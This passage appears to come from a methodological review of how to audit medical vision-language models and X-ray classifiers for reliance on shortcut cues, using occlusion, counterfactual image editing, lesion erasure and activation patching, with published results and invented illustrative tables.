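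**A covered image is unlike any training image.** A model may change its answer because a black rectangle has appeared, regardless of what it covers. The colour also matters on a chest film. Air appears dark, so a black patch could resemble a pneumothorax, while a pale one could resemble pneumonia. The auditor should try more than one fill and, as a control, cover an area of equal size elsewhere in the image.

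The control's position can change the result. When Lotfinia and colleagues put it in a corner of the film, MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 5.6% of its correct answers, compared with 15.3% when it lay mostly at the mirrored position in the chest. Reporting both results gives a range. The corner is too easy a comparison because a cover there hides little anatomy, while the mirrored position can be too hard because diseases such as pulmonary oedema often affect both lungs, and the control then hides real evidence.

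Inpainting fills the gap with plausible tissue, which makes the cover less conspicuous, but the new tissue needs its own control edit. Results can differ greatly from those obtained with a crude cover. Gurram and colleagues found that nine VLMs returned no findings and a request for a better image when given a plain grey image, but reported the lesion in 41–62% of images from which it had been erased.

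Auditors can also avoid painting over the image by removing part of the image encoder's output instead. *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout) selects, removes or randomly samples the encoder's output in a report-writing VLM before it reaches the language model. But many encoders mix information between patches, so removing the output for one patch may leave traces of it in the others. This method also requires access to the model's internals.

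**Signs of disease can extend beyond the mask.** Enlarging the mask in steps, as Sourget and colleagues did, shows whether the signal disappears near the region or persists far from it. Each step also hides more outside cues and makes the image look less natural, so the control cover has to grow at the same rate. Auditors should also inspect the masks. *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020) reports that its software outlined some lesions only partly and missed others altogether, which leaves all or part of those lesions visible after masking.

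**Covering one cue at a time can miss both.** Sourget and colleagues used SHAP to map influential areas on PadChest films. The maps suggested that networks detected an enlarged heart partly from a pacemaker when there was one, and from the heart itself when there wasn't. If a film shows both and either is enough, covering only one doesn't change the output. SHAP can still detect both cues because it covers many combinations of image segments and averages how much each segment adds. Suppose the output is 1 when either cue is visible and 0 when neither is. Each cue adds 1 if the other is covered and 0 if it isn't, so SHAP gives each a credit of ½, while covering them one at a time would give each 0.

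The auditor can get the same information about specific suspected cues by covering them together. Ten cues make 45 pairs but 1,024 possible combinations, so it is sensible to test every pair and then cover everything outside the region at once.

### Reliance or false alarm

A model that keeps answering yes after the region has been covered may be using an outside cue, or it may just tend to answer yes. Covering the same area on films without the finding distinguishes these explanations. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this comparison.

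| "Yes" on covered films with the finding | "Yes" on covered films without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | Mostly a habit of answering yes |
| 60% | 10% | The model uses something that the mask did not hide |
| 10% | 10% | The model needs the region, or the cover makes it answer no |

The pattern in the middle row should worry an auditor. It is convincing when three conditions hold: the mask shapes alone do not predict the disease, the difference remains when the masks are enlarged by a generous margin, and clinicians can't make the diagnosis from the same covered films. The pneumonia result from PadChest meets the last two reasonably well. Sourget and colleagues did not test the mask shapes alone, but their enlarged masks eventually covered most of the film, and little of the lungs' outline can have remained by then. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that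 those networks used something outside the lungs, though it doesn't identify the cue.

With a tight outline and no control cover, the same pattern is often a false alarm, especially for findings such as effusion that lie at the edge of the region. For this reason, the effusion and heart results from PadChest can't count against the networks, even though the networks scored high without the lungs.

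For the bottom row, the equal-sized control distinguishes between the two explanations. If covering an irrelevant area also turns most answers to no, the test has failed and provides no evidence about the region. If the answers don't change, the model needed the region but may also have needed a cue outside it. The auditor can check by covering possible cues, such as the drain, while keeping the lungs visible.

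Occlusion is least able to detect cues that have no boundary, such as a scanner's contrast and sharpness.

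## Editing one feature and leaving the rest

Occlusion leaves a visible hole in the image, and a model may react to the hole. A counterfactual edit fills the same space with something plausible, such as clear lung in place of pneumonia. Some editing methods can also change features with no boundary, such as the direction of the X-ray beam.

As with occlusion, an auditor can remove the disease and leave the suspected cue, or change the cue and leave the disease. If a film shows a pneumothorax and a chest drain, removing the pneumothorax produces an image of a healed patient who still has the drain, and removing the drain produces an image of an untreated patient. Hospitals see both kinds of patient, but a test set may contain very few of them.

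Removing the disease from an image can show that a model relies on a cue nobody suspected, but not which cue. An auditor can identify the cue by changing it, but has to suspect it first.

### How to edit an image

The simplest method is to copy pixels, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between films. Inpainting instead replaces a region with plausible tissue.

A *diffusion model* is a network that learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes each image *x*₀ with random noise ε:

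*xₜ* = √ᾱₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* rises, so the image gradually disappears. The network learns to estimate ε from the mixture and a caption. To edit a film, the program adds noise to it and then removes the noise step by step under a new caption, such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal film. At each step the network estimates the noise with and without the caption, and the program exaggerates the difference:

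ε̂ = ε(without) + *w* × [ε(with) − ε(without)]

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) sets *w* to 15, high enough to remove a disease completely. It applies the formula only inside an *edit mask* drawn around the disease. After every step, it restores the original content inside a *keep mask*, drawn, for example, around a drain. The rest of the film can change slightly, which avoids a visible seam.

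*Flow models* can edit features that no mask can enclose. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents one called RadCF. It learns a path between each X-ray and random noise, given labels for the patient's age and sex, the beam direction and whether there is a pleural effusion. To edit an X-ray, the model follows the path to the noise under the true labels, changes one label, and follows the path back. The noise should preserve what is particular to the patient, so that only features that depend on the changed label differ in the new X-ray.

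All these methods can change more than the auditor intended, so each needs its own control edit.

| Method | Likely unwanted changes | Suitable control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste | Seams, mismatched brightness | Paste a patch of the same size that contains no cue |
| Inpainting | Unnaturally smooth or repeated texture | Fill a region of the same shape elsewhere |
| Diffusion with a caption | Features that often accompany the finding in the caption | Run the edit with a caption that fits the original film |
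| Flow with labels | Lost detail, features that often accompany the label | Go to noise and back with every label unchanged |

The controls for diffusion and flow models show the effect of passing a film through the editor, but not the effect of features that change along with the caption or label.

### Healed lungs with the drain still in place

Pérez-García and colleagues trained their diffusion model on 487,680 chest films. When they used a caption without masks to remove a pneumothorax, the edit could also remove the chest drain, because the two occur together in the training films. Removing signs of COVID-19 this way also removed the corner markers. An auditor using such edits would delete the disease and the cue together, so a model that relied entirely on the drain would pass the audit.

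With masks, they produced 628 films that had a drain but no pneumothorax, compared with only 16 in the real test set. They also removed signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 films while leaving everything outside the radiologists' boxes in place. They then tested two models for each disease, one they expected to rely on shortcuts and one trained to be sounder.

| Model | Accuracy on real test films (%) | Accuracy after removing the disease (%) |
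|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, trained on positives and negatives from different hospitals | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19, trained on positives and negatives from one Spanish collection | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax, trained only on yes-or-no labels | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline the pneumothorax and the drain | 93.7 | 81.7 |

The edit removed the pneumothorax from every edited film, so the correct answer for each is "no". The third model still reported a pneumothorax on about 82% of them.

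The sounder models provide a check on the edits, because they would probably have failed too if the edits had left obvious signs of disease or traces resembling it. This check is weaker than a control edit on the same model, because two models can react differently to the same trace. The researchers also used software to discard edits that did not seem to match the new caption, so the remaining films are a selected group. They acknowledge that masks reduce unwanted changes but cannot rule them out.

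### Erasing lesions from 219 images

Gurram and colleagues tested VLMs on 507 cases from public collections of colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. Experts had outlined a lesion in 219 of the cases, and the other 288 had no lesion. For each lesion, Gurram and colleagues made two edited images with the inpainting program LaMa. In the *erased image*, LaMa fills in the lesion and a five-pixel margin around it. In the *control edit*, it fills in a region of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion intact. The question is the same for every version of the image, for example "Is there a polyp in this image?"

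They say that a model *denies* the lesion if it answers "absent" or refers the case without deciding. Their main measure is the *evidence sensitivity gap* (ESG):

ESG = Pr(denied | erased) − Pr(denied | control edit)

The table applies the formula to four invented models, each tested on 100 lesions.

| Invented model | Denied after erasure | Denied after control edit | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the lesion | 80 | 10 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |
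| Always reports the finding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers "absent" | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Without the control edit, the last two models would look perfect.

Gurram and colleagues tested nine commercial VLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October and November 2026. The models were correct on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images that showed a lesion, but still reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images with the lesion erased. The table includes four of these commercial models, two open models, and MedScope-4B, which the team trained on edited images.

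| Model | Lesion images correct (%) | Finding reported on erased images (%) | Finding reported on lesion-free images (%) | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4 | 41.1 | 9.0 | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6 | 52.1 | 23.3 | 0.342 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8 | 58.9 | 30.9 | 0.324 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8 | 61.6 | 27.8 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.8 | 42.0 | 19.4 | 0.338 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4 | 5.5 | 24.7 | 0.146 |
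| MedScope-4B | 84.9 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 0.758 |

Accuracy on ordinary images would not have revealed these differences. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most accurate of the nine models on lesion images, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash reported more erased lesions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported few erased lesions mainly because it reported few lesions at all, so an auditor must also report accuracy on lesion images.

In colonoscopy, the commercial models reported 26.9% of erased polyps when asked about a polyp and 52.4% when asked about any abnormality. However, the two questions were asked about different images, and a yes to the general question is correct if the image shows another abnormality. The question alone can't explain why the models still reported findings after the polyps were erased, because they reported nothing on the plain grey images mentioned earlier.

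Something else in the erased images must therefore have contributed, possibly the surrounding tissue, an instrument, what was left of the lesion or a trace of the editing. An answer that persists after erasure does not depend on the erased pixels alone, but the test does not show what else it depends on or where in the image that is.

### Had the lesions really gone?

To check whether the lesions were gone, a radiologist and a gastroenterologist read 212 of the images without knowing which had been edited. Of the 36 LaMa erasures in their own specialties, they accepted 20 as free of the finding and still saw it in 16. The erasures therefore failed the standard Gurram and colleagues had set in advance, which was that the specialists accept all 36. Some of the rejections may be mistakes, since the specialists also reported a finding on 5 of 36 unedited images labelled lesion-free.

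The nine commercial models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%) on the 20 erasures that a specialist accepted as clear, and 64.6% of the time on the 16 that a specialist rejected. The accepted images therefore produced a little under half of the answers in this sample that still reported the finding. Leftover signs of the finding explain part of this persistence but probably not all of it. The evidence is thin because there were only 20 accepted images and one specialist for each type of image. More radiologists are still reading the images.

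Some diseases are hard to erase from an image. A brain tumour pushes nearby tissue out of place, and a breast mass can cast a shadow on an ultrasound image, so signs of the disease extend beyond its outline. Gurram and colleagues excluded 623 diffuse chest findings for this reason. Doctors recognise a pneumothorax partly by the absence of lung markings, so filling in its outline may not remove it. An audit that relies on erasure should therefore use only compact lesions, and specialists should check a sample of the edits for each type of image.

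### A model trained on erased images

MedScope-4B is a version of the open model Qwen3.5-4B that Gurram and colleagues trained on erased, control-edited and unedited images. In the main test, it reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present. Because its training and test images came from the same editing procedure, it might have learned to answer "absent" whenever it detected an edit. The edits were detectable, since a classifier trained to distinguish control-edited images from untouched ones achieved an AUC of 0.826.

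The control edits are good evidence against that explanation. MedScope-4B denied the lesion in 90.4% of erased images but only 14.6% of control-edited ones, which gives its ESG of 0.758. The team ran further checks on an early version of the model:

| Edit, all made with LaMa | Lesion denied (%) |
|---|---|
| Region filled in far from the lesion | 4.2 |
| Ring filled in around the intact lesion | 7.7 |
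| Lesion erased, then its pixels pasted back | 7.0 |
| Half of the lesion erased | 19.6 |
| Whole lesion erased | 86.7 |

Pasting the lesion back would have made little difference if the model had been reacting only to traces of editing. Unfamiliar editing tools did have some effect. With a program not used in training, the model denied 20.3% of intact lesions after the ring edit and 12.6% after the distant edit. A version trained on erasures without control edits denied 43.2% of intact lesions after a distant edit with the unfamiliar program. Adding control edits to the training reduced this to 16.0%.

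MedScope-4B did much worse on unedited images. Gurram and colleagues took 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos. Both frames in a pair came from the same video, but only one showed a polyp. The *natural ESG* is the share of polyp-free frames on which the model reported no polyp, minus the share of polyp frames on which it did the same. MedScope-4B scored 0.243, the same as the model it was built from, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466.

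This measure slightly understates MedScope-4B's performance because the model often responded with a request for a better image, which does not count as denying the polyp. It reported a polyp on only 2 polyp-free frames, compared with 15 for the original model, but it also found fewer polyps (36 compared with 40). It did worse on chest films, answering "absent" on every film from 100 new patients with a pneumothorax. Its training had included few questions about pneumothorax, and the correct answer to most of them was "absent".

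Adding unedited colonoscopy frames and chest films to the training data raised the natural ESG from 0.422 for MedScope-4B to 0.612 for the new version at a hospital that had supplied no training data. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on edited images. If so, a high ESG may not carry over to real patients, and the audit needs both unedited pairs and an editing tool that the developer did not use.

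### Changing the cue instead

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) edited the cue and left the disease unchanged. They used a classifier trained to recognise the cue to guide a diffusion model in adding or removing it, and restricted the changes to the area that differed most from the original. They trained networks on sets in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the diseased images also had the cue, then added or removed the cue in a balanced test set. The table gives the average size of the change in predicted probability.

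| Disease and cue | 50% had the cue | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

In the 50% sets, the cue gave no information about the disease, yet editing pacemakers still changed the prediction by an average of 0.12 in either direction. Most of that change probably came from the editing itself, which a control edit would have measured. The direction of the change helps to separate this effect from reliance on the pacemaker. Removing pacemakers lowered the average prediction by 0.40 in the 100% network but barely changed it in the 50% network, where increases and decreases cancelled out. An auditor should report both the average signed change and the average absolute change.

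The smaller numbers for drains do not show that networks rely on them less, because a weak edit understates how much a model relies on a cue. The pacemaker edits changed the guiding classifier's confidence that the cue was present by 0.76 on average, but the drain edits changed it by only 0.22, so many drains may have been only partly removed or added.

Xing and colleagues used RadCF to test beam direction, a cue that affects the whole film. They built ten training sets with an increasingly strong link between beam direction and pleural effusion. In the most extreme set, 81.0% of films with the beam entering from the back showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of films with it entering from the front. They trained a network on each set, then used RadCF to reverse the apparent beam direction in the test films.

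The share of answers that changed rose from 11% with the weakest link to 47% with the strongest, while the AUC on real films stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. An auditor who saw an AUC near the bottom of that range might suspect a weak model, but could not tell from the AUC that the model relied on beam direction.

The 47% figure is imprecise. In a related experiment with the same strongest link, the share was 59%, and it varied widely between training runs. The edits were also imperfect. According to a separate classifier, only about 73% of the films kept their effusion status after the change of beam direction. Some of these apparent changes are classifier errors, but when an edit really adds or removes an effusion, a sound network should change its answer. When the researchers flipped, shifted and recoloured the original films as a control, the share of answers that changed stayed flat as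 the link grew stronger, but this control does not test for traces left by RadCF.

Even so, the rise is persuasive. Accidental changes to the effusion, or traces of the editor, could explain why 11% of the answers changed when the link was weakest, but the same editor made the changes for all ten networks, so they can't easily explain why the share grew as the link got stronger. Most audits will not have ten versions of a model to compare, and a single figure of, say, 20% would be much harder to interpret.

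Measuring whether an edit worked can be just as uncertain. When Xing and colleagues used RadCF to add or remove effusions, the success rate on the same films ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, depending on which of six classifiers judged the edits. An audit should therefore report which person or model judged its edits.

### When the editor adds something nobody requested

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model and a short caption, without masks, to add diseases to normal chest films. They edited 100 films to show each of eight findings, and a radiologist and a radiology resident each read half of the 800 results. The readers considered 93% realistic. For six of the findings, they saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of cases, and the team dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules. The readers saw no unedited films for comparison and knew or could easily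 have guessed that every film was artificial, so the 93% may be too high or too low.

Cooke and colleagues then tested four chest X-ray models. In all four, adding one finding raised the scores for others. In ELIXR-B, for example, edits that added other findings raised the scores for pneumonia and pulmonary oedema by 58 to 75 percentile points. The team concluded that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another.

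The reader study casts doubt on part of that conclusion. For most other findings, 35% to 50% of the films edited to show the finding also showed an enlarged heart, and for oedema the figure was 92%. Oedema also appeared unrequested in half of the films edited to show nodules and in 46% of those edited to show an enlarged heart. If the editor enlarges the heart while adding a lung mass, a model is right to give a higher score for an enlarged heart.

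Percentiles can exaggerate the effect too. Normal films tend to have low scores, and where many scores are close together, a small rise in probability can move a film past thousands of others. The test also lacked a control edit, such as running each normal film through the editor with a caption for a normal film. The results give good reason to suspect that these models confuse diseases, but they do not show how often this happens.

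One remedy is to restore every pixel outside the edited region at the end. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, do this with a mask *A* that the editor predicts for each request:

final image = (1 − *A*) × original + *A* × edited version

Where *A* is 0, the final image is identical to the original. On 2,400 requests to add or remove a finding, their editor made unintended changes to other findings or devices in 0.8% of cases, compared with 7.0% for RadEdit on the same requests. In a blinded check of 240 requests, two readers found such changes in 1.7% of cases for their editor and 7.1% for RadEdit. Without the final copying step, their editor's rate on the full set rose to 4.1%.

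Copying preserves the pixels outside the mask, but it does not show that the mask is in the right place or that the disease inside it looks as it should. It also does not work for changing the beam direction, because that affects the whole film. All 2,400 requests used films from one American collection, so the rates could be higher elsewhere.

### Cues that nobody thinks to edit

Pérez-García and colleagues note that people still have to guess how a model might fail before they can build the edit that tests for it. If an auditor edits the drain, the marker and the beam direction one at a time, and the answers never change, the model may still rely on a fourth cue, or on several of these cues that can substitute for one another.

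Erasing the disease from an image tests for every remaining cue at once, which gives some protection against overlooking one. A model may still report a finding after the erasure, and its answers on disease-free images show how much of this comes from a general tendency to answer yes. Gemini 4 Argon reported a finding on 9.0% of lesion-free images but 41.1% of erased ones, so that tendency is unlikely to explain most of the findings it still reported after erasure. Nobody has yet identified what does.

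## Patching the model's internal activations

Editing a film can show that a marker changes a model's answer, but not how. *Activation patching* can help trace the marker's influence through the model. The auditor copies internal values from the model's run on one film into its run on another, then measures how far the answer shifts toward the one the model gave for the first film.

### Three runs and a fraction

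A VLM processes *tokens*, each of which initially represents a patch of the image or a piece of a word. MedGemma-27B, which Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested with and without radiology reports, resizes a film to 896 by 896 pixels and turns it into 256 tokens, so each token covers about 56 by 56 pixels. Each token is a list of 5,376 numbers, called its *activations*, which the model's 62 layers update in turn. Within a layer, *attention heads* copy information between tokens, and then another block processes each token separately.

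Patching takes three runs with the same question:

1. The model receives the original film, and the auditor saves its activations.
2. The model receives an altered film.
3. The model receives the altered film again, but the auditor overwrites some of its activations with the saved ones. These may belong to a few tokens, a whole layer or a single attention head. The rest of the run continues as usual.

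For each run, the auditor records the *margin* M = log p(yes) − log p(no), which is positive when the model prefers "yes". The recovery is the share of the gap between the two films that the patch restores:

R = (M_patched − M_altered) / (M_original − M_altered)

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the original margin. Recovery can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

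### A pair of films that differ only in the marker

Suppose a VLM reports pneumonia on a film with hospital A's marker, but not after an editor replaces the marker with hospital B's. The auditor patches an early layer and gets these invented results:

| Run | Margin | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Film with hospital A's marker | 2.0 | 1 |
| Same film with hospital B's marker | −1.0 | 0 |
| Second film, marker tokens copied from the first | 1.4 | 0.80 |
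| Second film, lung tokens copied from the first | −0.7 | 0.10 |
| Second film, a few tokens elsewhere copied from the first | −0.9 | 0.03 |

For the marker tokens, R = (1.4 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.80. The margin is above zero again, so the answer returns to yes. The last row is a control, which serves the same purpose as occluding an area of equal size elsewhere in the image.

Both films have the same lungs, so copying the lung tokens can change the answer only if information about the marker has already reached them. The lung row therefore does not show that the model hardly uses the lungs. In a later layer, the lung tokens might have a recovery of 0.80 because they carry information about the marker, and a careless auditor would conclude that the model was relying on the lungs.

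To test the lungs, the auditor needs a second pair of films that have the same marker but differ in the disease. Each recovery is a fraction of its own pair's gap, so comparing the two would not show whether the marker or the disease matters more. The auditor can learn that before patching by measuring how far each change to the film moves the margin. If swapping the marker moves it by 3.0 and erasing the pneumonia moves it by 0.5, the marker matters more on this film.

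Recovery is unreliable when the gap in margin between the paired images is small. If the marker moves the margin by only 0.05, a patch that happens to move it by the same amount gets a recovery of 1. The auditor should patch only pairs with a clear gap and report how many pairs this excludes.

How the second image differs from the first also affects the result. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, argue that adding noise to a whole image can make it unlike anything in the model's training data and give misleading results. They edited only the object, attribute or relation that the question was about, and discarded about 10% of the edits after inspecting them. In the two VLMs they patched, objects mattered most in layers 5–10, and attributes and relations in layers 9–15. An auditor who patches only one layer could miss a cue that matters in another.

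### Where the image's influence sits

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) patched nine VLMs using pictures of objects in unusual colours. For example, they showed a model a picture of a blue banana and copied in activations from its run on a yellow one. They used 100 pairs of pictures per model and patched a layer partway through the network.

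| Tokens overwritten | Answers that changed from the colour shown to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

The model produces its answer at the last token, and researchers who study text-only models usually patch there. In this experiment, patching there would have suggested that the layer did not matter.

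The question was the same in both runs, so by design the difference between them had to start in the image tokens. The experiment showed that most of this difference was still in those tokens partway through the network.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, instead kept the picture and changed the question, from the colour of the strawberry "here" to the colour a strawberry "usually" has. Patching the last token then did change answers, mostly when applied in the second half of the network. Whether a patch works therefore depends on the layer and on what differs between the two runs.

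The closest precedent for a patching test that compares markers with lungs is a study of bar charts. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) changed the height of one bar by one step and asked two VLMs for its value. Over 500 pairs of charts, patching the tokens at the changed top of the bar gave an average recovery of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the model and the method of matching tokens to pixels. Patching the tokens over the body of the bar, where no pixel had changed, still gave 0.33 to 0.49.

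So a token's position does not fully determine its content, partly because the image encoder mixes information between patches. Some tokens also cover both changed and unchanged pixels, which may account for part of the recovery from the body. An auditor can reduce this overlap by leaving a gap between the marker tokens and the region tokens, but the gap does not reduce the encoder's mixing.

Information also moves between tokens as it passes through the layers. When Niu and colleagues swapped the entries in a chart's legend, patching the legend tokens worked in early layers but lost its effect in later ones. By the middle layers, patching the words in the question that named the bar's series worked instead. To test whether the two effects were connected, they restored the legend tokens in early layers and then reset those words to their altered values, which weakened the effect of the first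 patch. A marker's influence could move in the same way, so low recovery from patching the marker tokens in a late layer doesn't rule out reliance on the marker.

### Text that overrides the film

Patching has also helped explain why a misleading sentence can override what a medical image shows. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran medical and general VLMs on an image and question with and without such a sentence, then copied one layer's activations at a time from the run without the sentence into the run with it. The layers that best undid the sentence's effect were 12–17 in Hulu-Med 4B, a medical VLM, and 14–20 in InternVL3.5 4B, a general one.

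They then switched off individual attention heads in those layers. They chose as targets the heads whose removal made the model follow the sentence less without making it less accurate on ordinary questions. Fewer than 1% of all heads met both conditions. The table shows how often the models followed the misleading sentence on a set of radiology questions.

| Model and position of the sentence | All heads on (%) | Target heads off (%) | Same number of random heads off (%) |
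|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B, before the question | 44.6 | 14.4 | 40.8 |
| Hulu-Med 4B, just before the answer | 98.2 | 70.3 | 98.7 |
| InternVL3.5 4B, before the question | 21.7 | 7.4 | 24.0 |
| InternVL3.5 4B, just before the answer | 60.6 | 19.4 | 77.7 |

Turning off random heads serves the same purpose as a control edit and shows that the effect depends on which heads are off. Hulu-Med 4B still followed most sentences placed just before the answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a sentence in that position takes a shorter route that bypasses the target heads, but the table doesn't establish this.

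They also looked for heads that make a model give a diagnosis after the relevant region has been masked. On one test set, switching these heads off raised Hulu-Med 4B's share of "unknown" answers from 37.9% to 65.2%, while switching off random heads raised it to 45.5%. These heads were in later layers than the first group. Finding them helps explain why a model answers instead of declining, but it does not show which outside cue, if any, the answer came from.

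### Objects that are not in the picture

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied five general VLMs that sometimes report an object because it often appears in similar scenes. They added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored one component's activations at a time from the run without noise. They sorted the important components into a "grounding" pathway, which had larger effects when the model had answered correctly, and a "hallucination" pathway, which had larger effects when it had reported an absent object.

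Turning down components in the hallucination pathway reduced false reports by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. When the team turned down random components in three of the models, false reports rose slightly. Turning down the pathway components at the same settings also reduced errors about relations between objects in three of the models, but had much less effect on errors about attributes such as colour. Components found by studying one kind of error may therefore not account for another.

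The label "grounding" can be misleading. When a model had reported an absent object, restoring its grounding components pushed it towards that wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's prior expectations dominated these components. But the result could also arise because restoring an important component tends to move the noisy run towards the model's answer on the clean picture, whether or not that answer is correct. A component that restores a correct diagnosis may therefore be carrying information about a drain rather than the disease.

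### No outside cue found this way so far

These studies mostly compare the influence of the image with that of text or the model's learned associations, whereas an audit for reliance on a marker or a drain has to compare the influence of different parts of the image. There appears to be no published case in which activation patching revealed a medical model's reliance on a cue outside the relevant region before the model was used on patients.

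*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) is the closest study to activation patching. It examined attention in an image network trained on everyday photographs. One of the network's 144 attention heads concentrated on the top-left corner in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. Replacing the corner text with plausible background raised that head's attention to the lungs by an average of 52% in those 123 X-rays and had almost no effect in the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi call this patching, but they edited the X-rays and did not copy activations between runs.

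They then switched off the head in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest films. The answer changed in 4.9% of the films where the head had concentrated on the corner and in 5.2% of the rest. When they also switched off two more suspect heads, the figures rose to 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information and that tests of the output therefore miss a real shortcut. But the classifier may simply not use the corner text, which would explain the results equally well. Comparing its diagnoses before and after erasing the text would have tested this, but they report only how erasing it affected attention.

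A model's attention to a region is weak evidence that it uses that region. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, compared medical VLMs' attention maps with the effect of covering each patch of a film in turn. For three versions of MedGemma-4B, the correlation between the two was slightly negative on one collection (−0.05 to −0.17) and close to zero on another.

### How patching can mislead

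Researchers can check whether patching finds the right components by building a model in which those components are already known. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) did this with networks of four layers and four heads per layer. When the right components were not the most active ones, the set chosen by patching had an average overlap of 0.80 with the right set, where 1 is a perfect match. Choosing the most active components gave 0.48. Patching still made mistakes, even though these networks are far simpler than a medical VLM.

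Patching can mislead an auditor when the model has backup routes. Suppose either of two heads can carry the marker's influence to the answer. Copying either head's values from the original film into the altered run restores the answer, so each head has a recovery of 1. But copying one head's values from the altered film into the original run changes nothing, because the other head still carries the original marker's influence. An auditor should therefore patch in both directions, and patch groups of components as well as single ones.

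Measurements on real models also show that adding up single-component scores doesn't give the effect of patching the components together. When Liu and colleagues restored a whole pathway at once, the effect averaged 0.32 times the sum of the individual effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) treats such hidden interactions between components as a general problem for patching.

Low scores for every component can also mislead. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) swapped the positions of two objects in a picture and patched every head in three VLMs. About 1% of the heads in the language model accounted for most of the effect, but no head in the image encoder had a recovery much above zero. The encoder must still pass on the objects' positions, probably through many heads at once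 or through other components.

A shortcut may also lack a single place to patch. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy, 2025) found that shortcuts in ordinary image classifiers were spread across the layers. The early layers mainly encoded the misleading feature, while the later ones mainly lost the legitimate features. Tracing a marker's influence would not reveal that loss.

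A patched run also combines activations that never occur together in normal use, and the mismatch itself may change the model's output. Niu and colleagues measured this by taking the bar height from one chart and the axis scale from another. InternVL3.5-8B did about as well as when both came from the same chart, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B recovered less. Switching heads off can cause the same problem, so Stöhr and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average rather than with zero.

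Patching needs access to a model's internals, as do the concept directions of Janizek and colleagues, and auditors lack that access for most commercial VLMs. With an open model, patching each image token separately at every layer of MedGemma-27B would take 256 × 62 = 15,872 runs for one pair of films. Liu and colleagues patched only two components per layer, and 1,000 questions still took between 2 and 18 hours per model on a powerful graphics card. Patching blocks of tokens at every few layers takes fewer runs but is less precise.

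### After an edit has shown the effect

If an edit and its control have shown that the marker is decisive, low recovery does not overturn that result, because the auditor may have patched the wrong tokens or layer. If the auditor only wants to know which parts of the film matter, covering one image patch at a time is simpler. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with 256 extra runs per film, using only the model's scores for the possible answers.

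Patching can also show the route a cue takes through the model, which may help a developer repair it. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues had already shown by swapping films that a written report made MedGemma-27B much less sensitive to the image. They then stopped the model from attending to the report's tokens, starting at different layers. Blocking from an early layer restored much of the lost sensitivity, while blocking from layer 32 onwards made no difference. By that layer the model no longer relied on direct access to the report, though other tokens could still carry information from it. Patching did not locate the effect more precisely.

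*PSF-Med* (2026) studied why medical VLMs change their answers when someone rewords a question, and focused on layer 17 of MedGemma-4B because activations there best predicted the changes. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributed the problem to the parts that process text and retrained layers 15–19 to make the answers more consistent. But Sadanandan and Behzadan report that greater consistency tended to come with less use of the image. One version, retrained across all its layers, gave the same answer with and without the image up to 77.9% of the time. After any repair based on a model's internals, the auditor should repeat the image swaps and edits on the repaired model.

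## Testing the model at other hospitals

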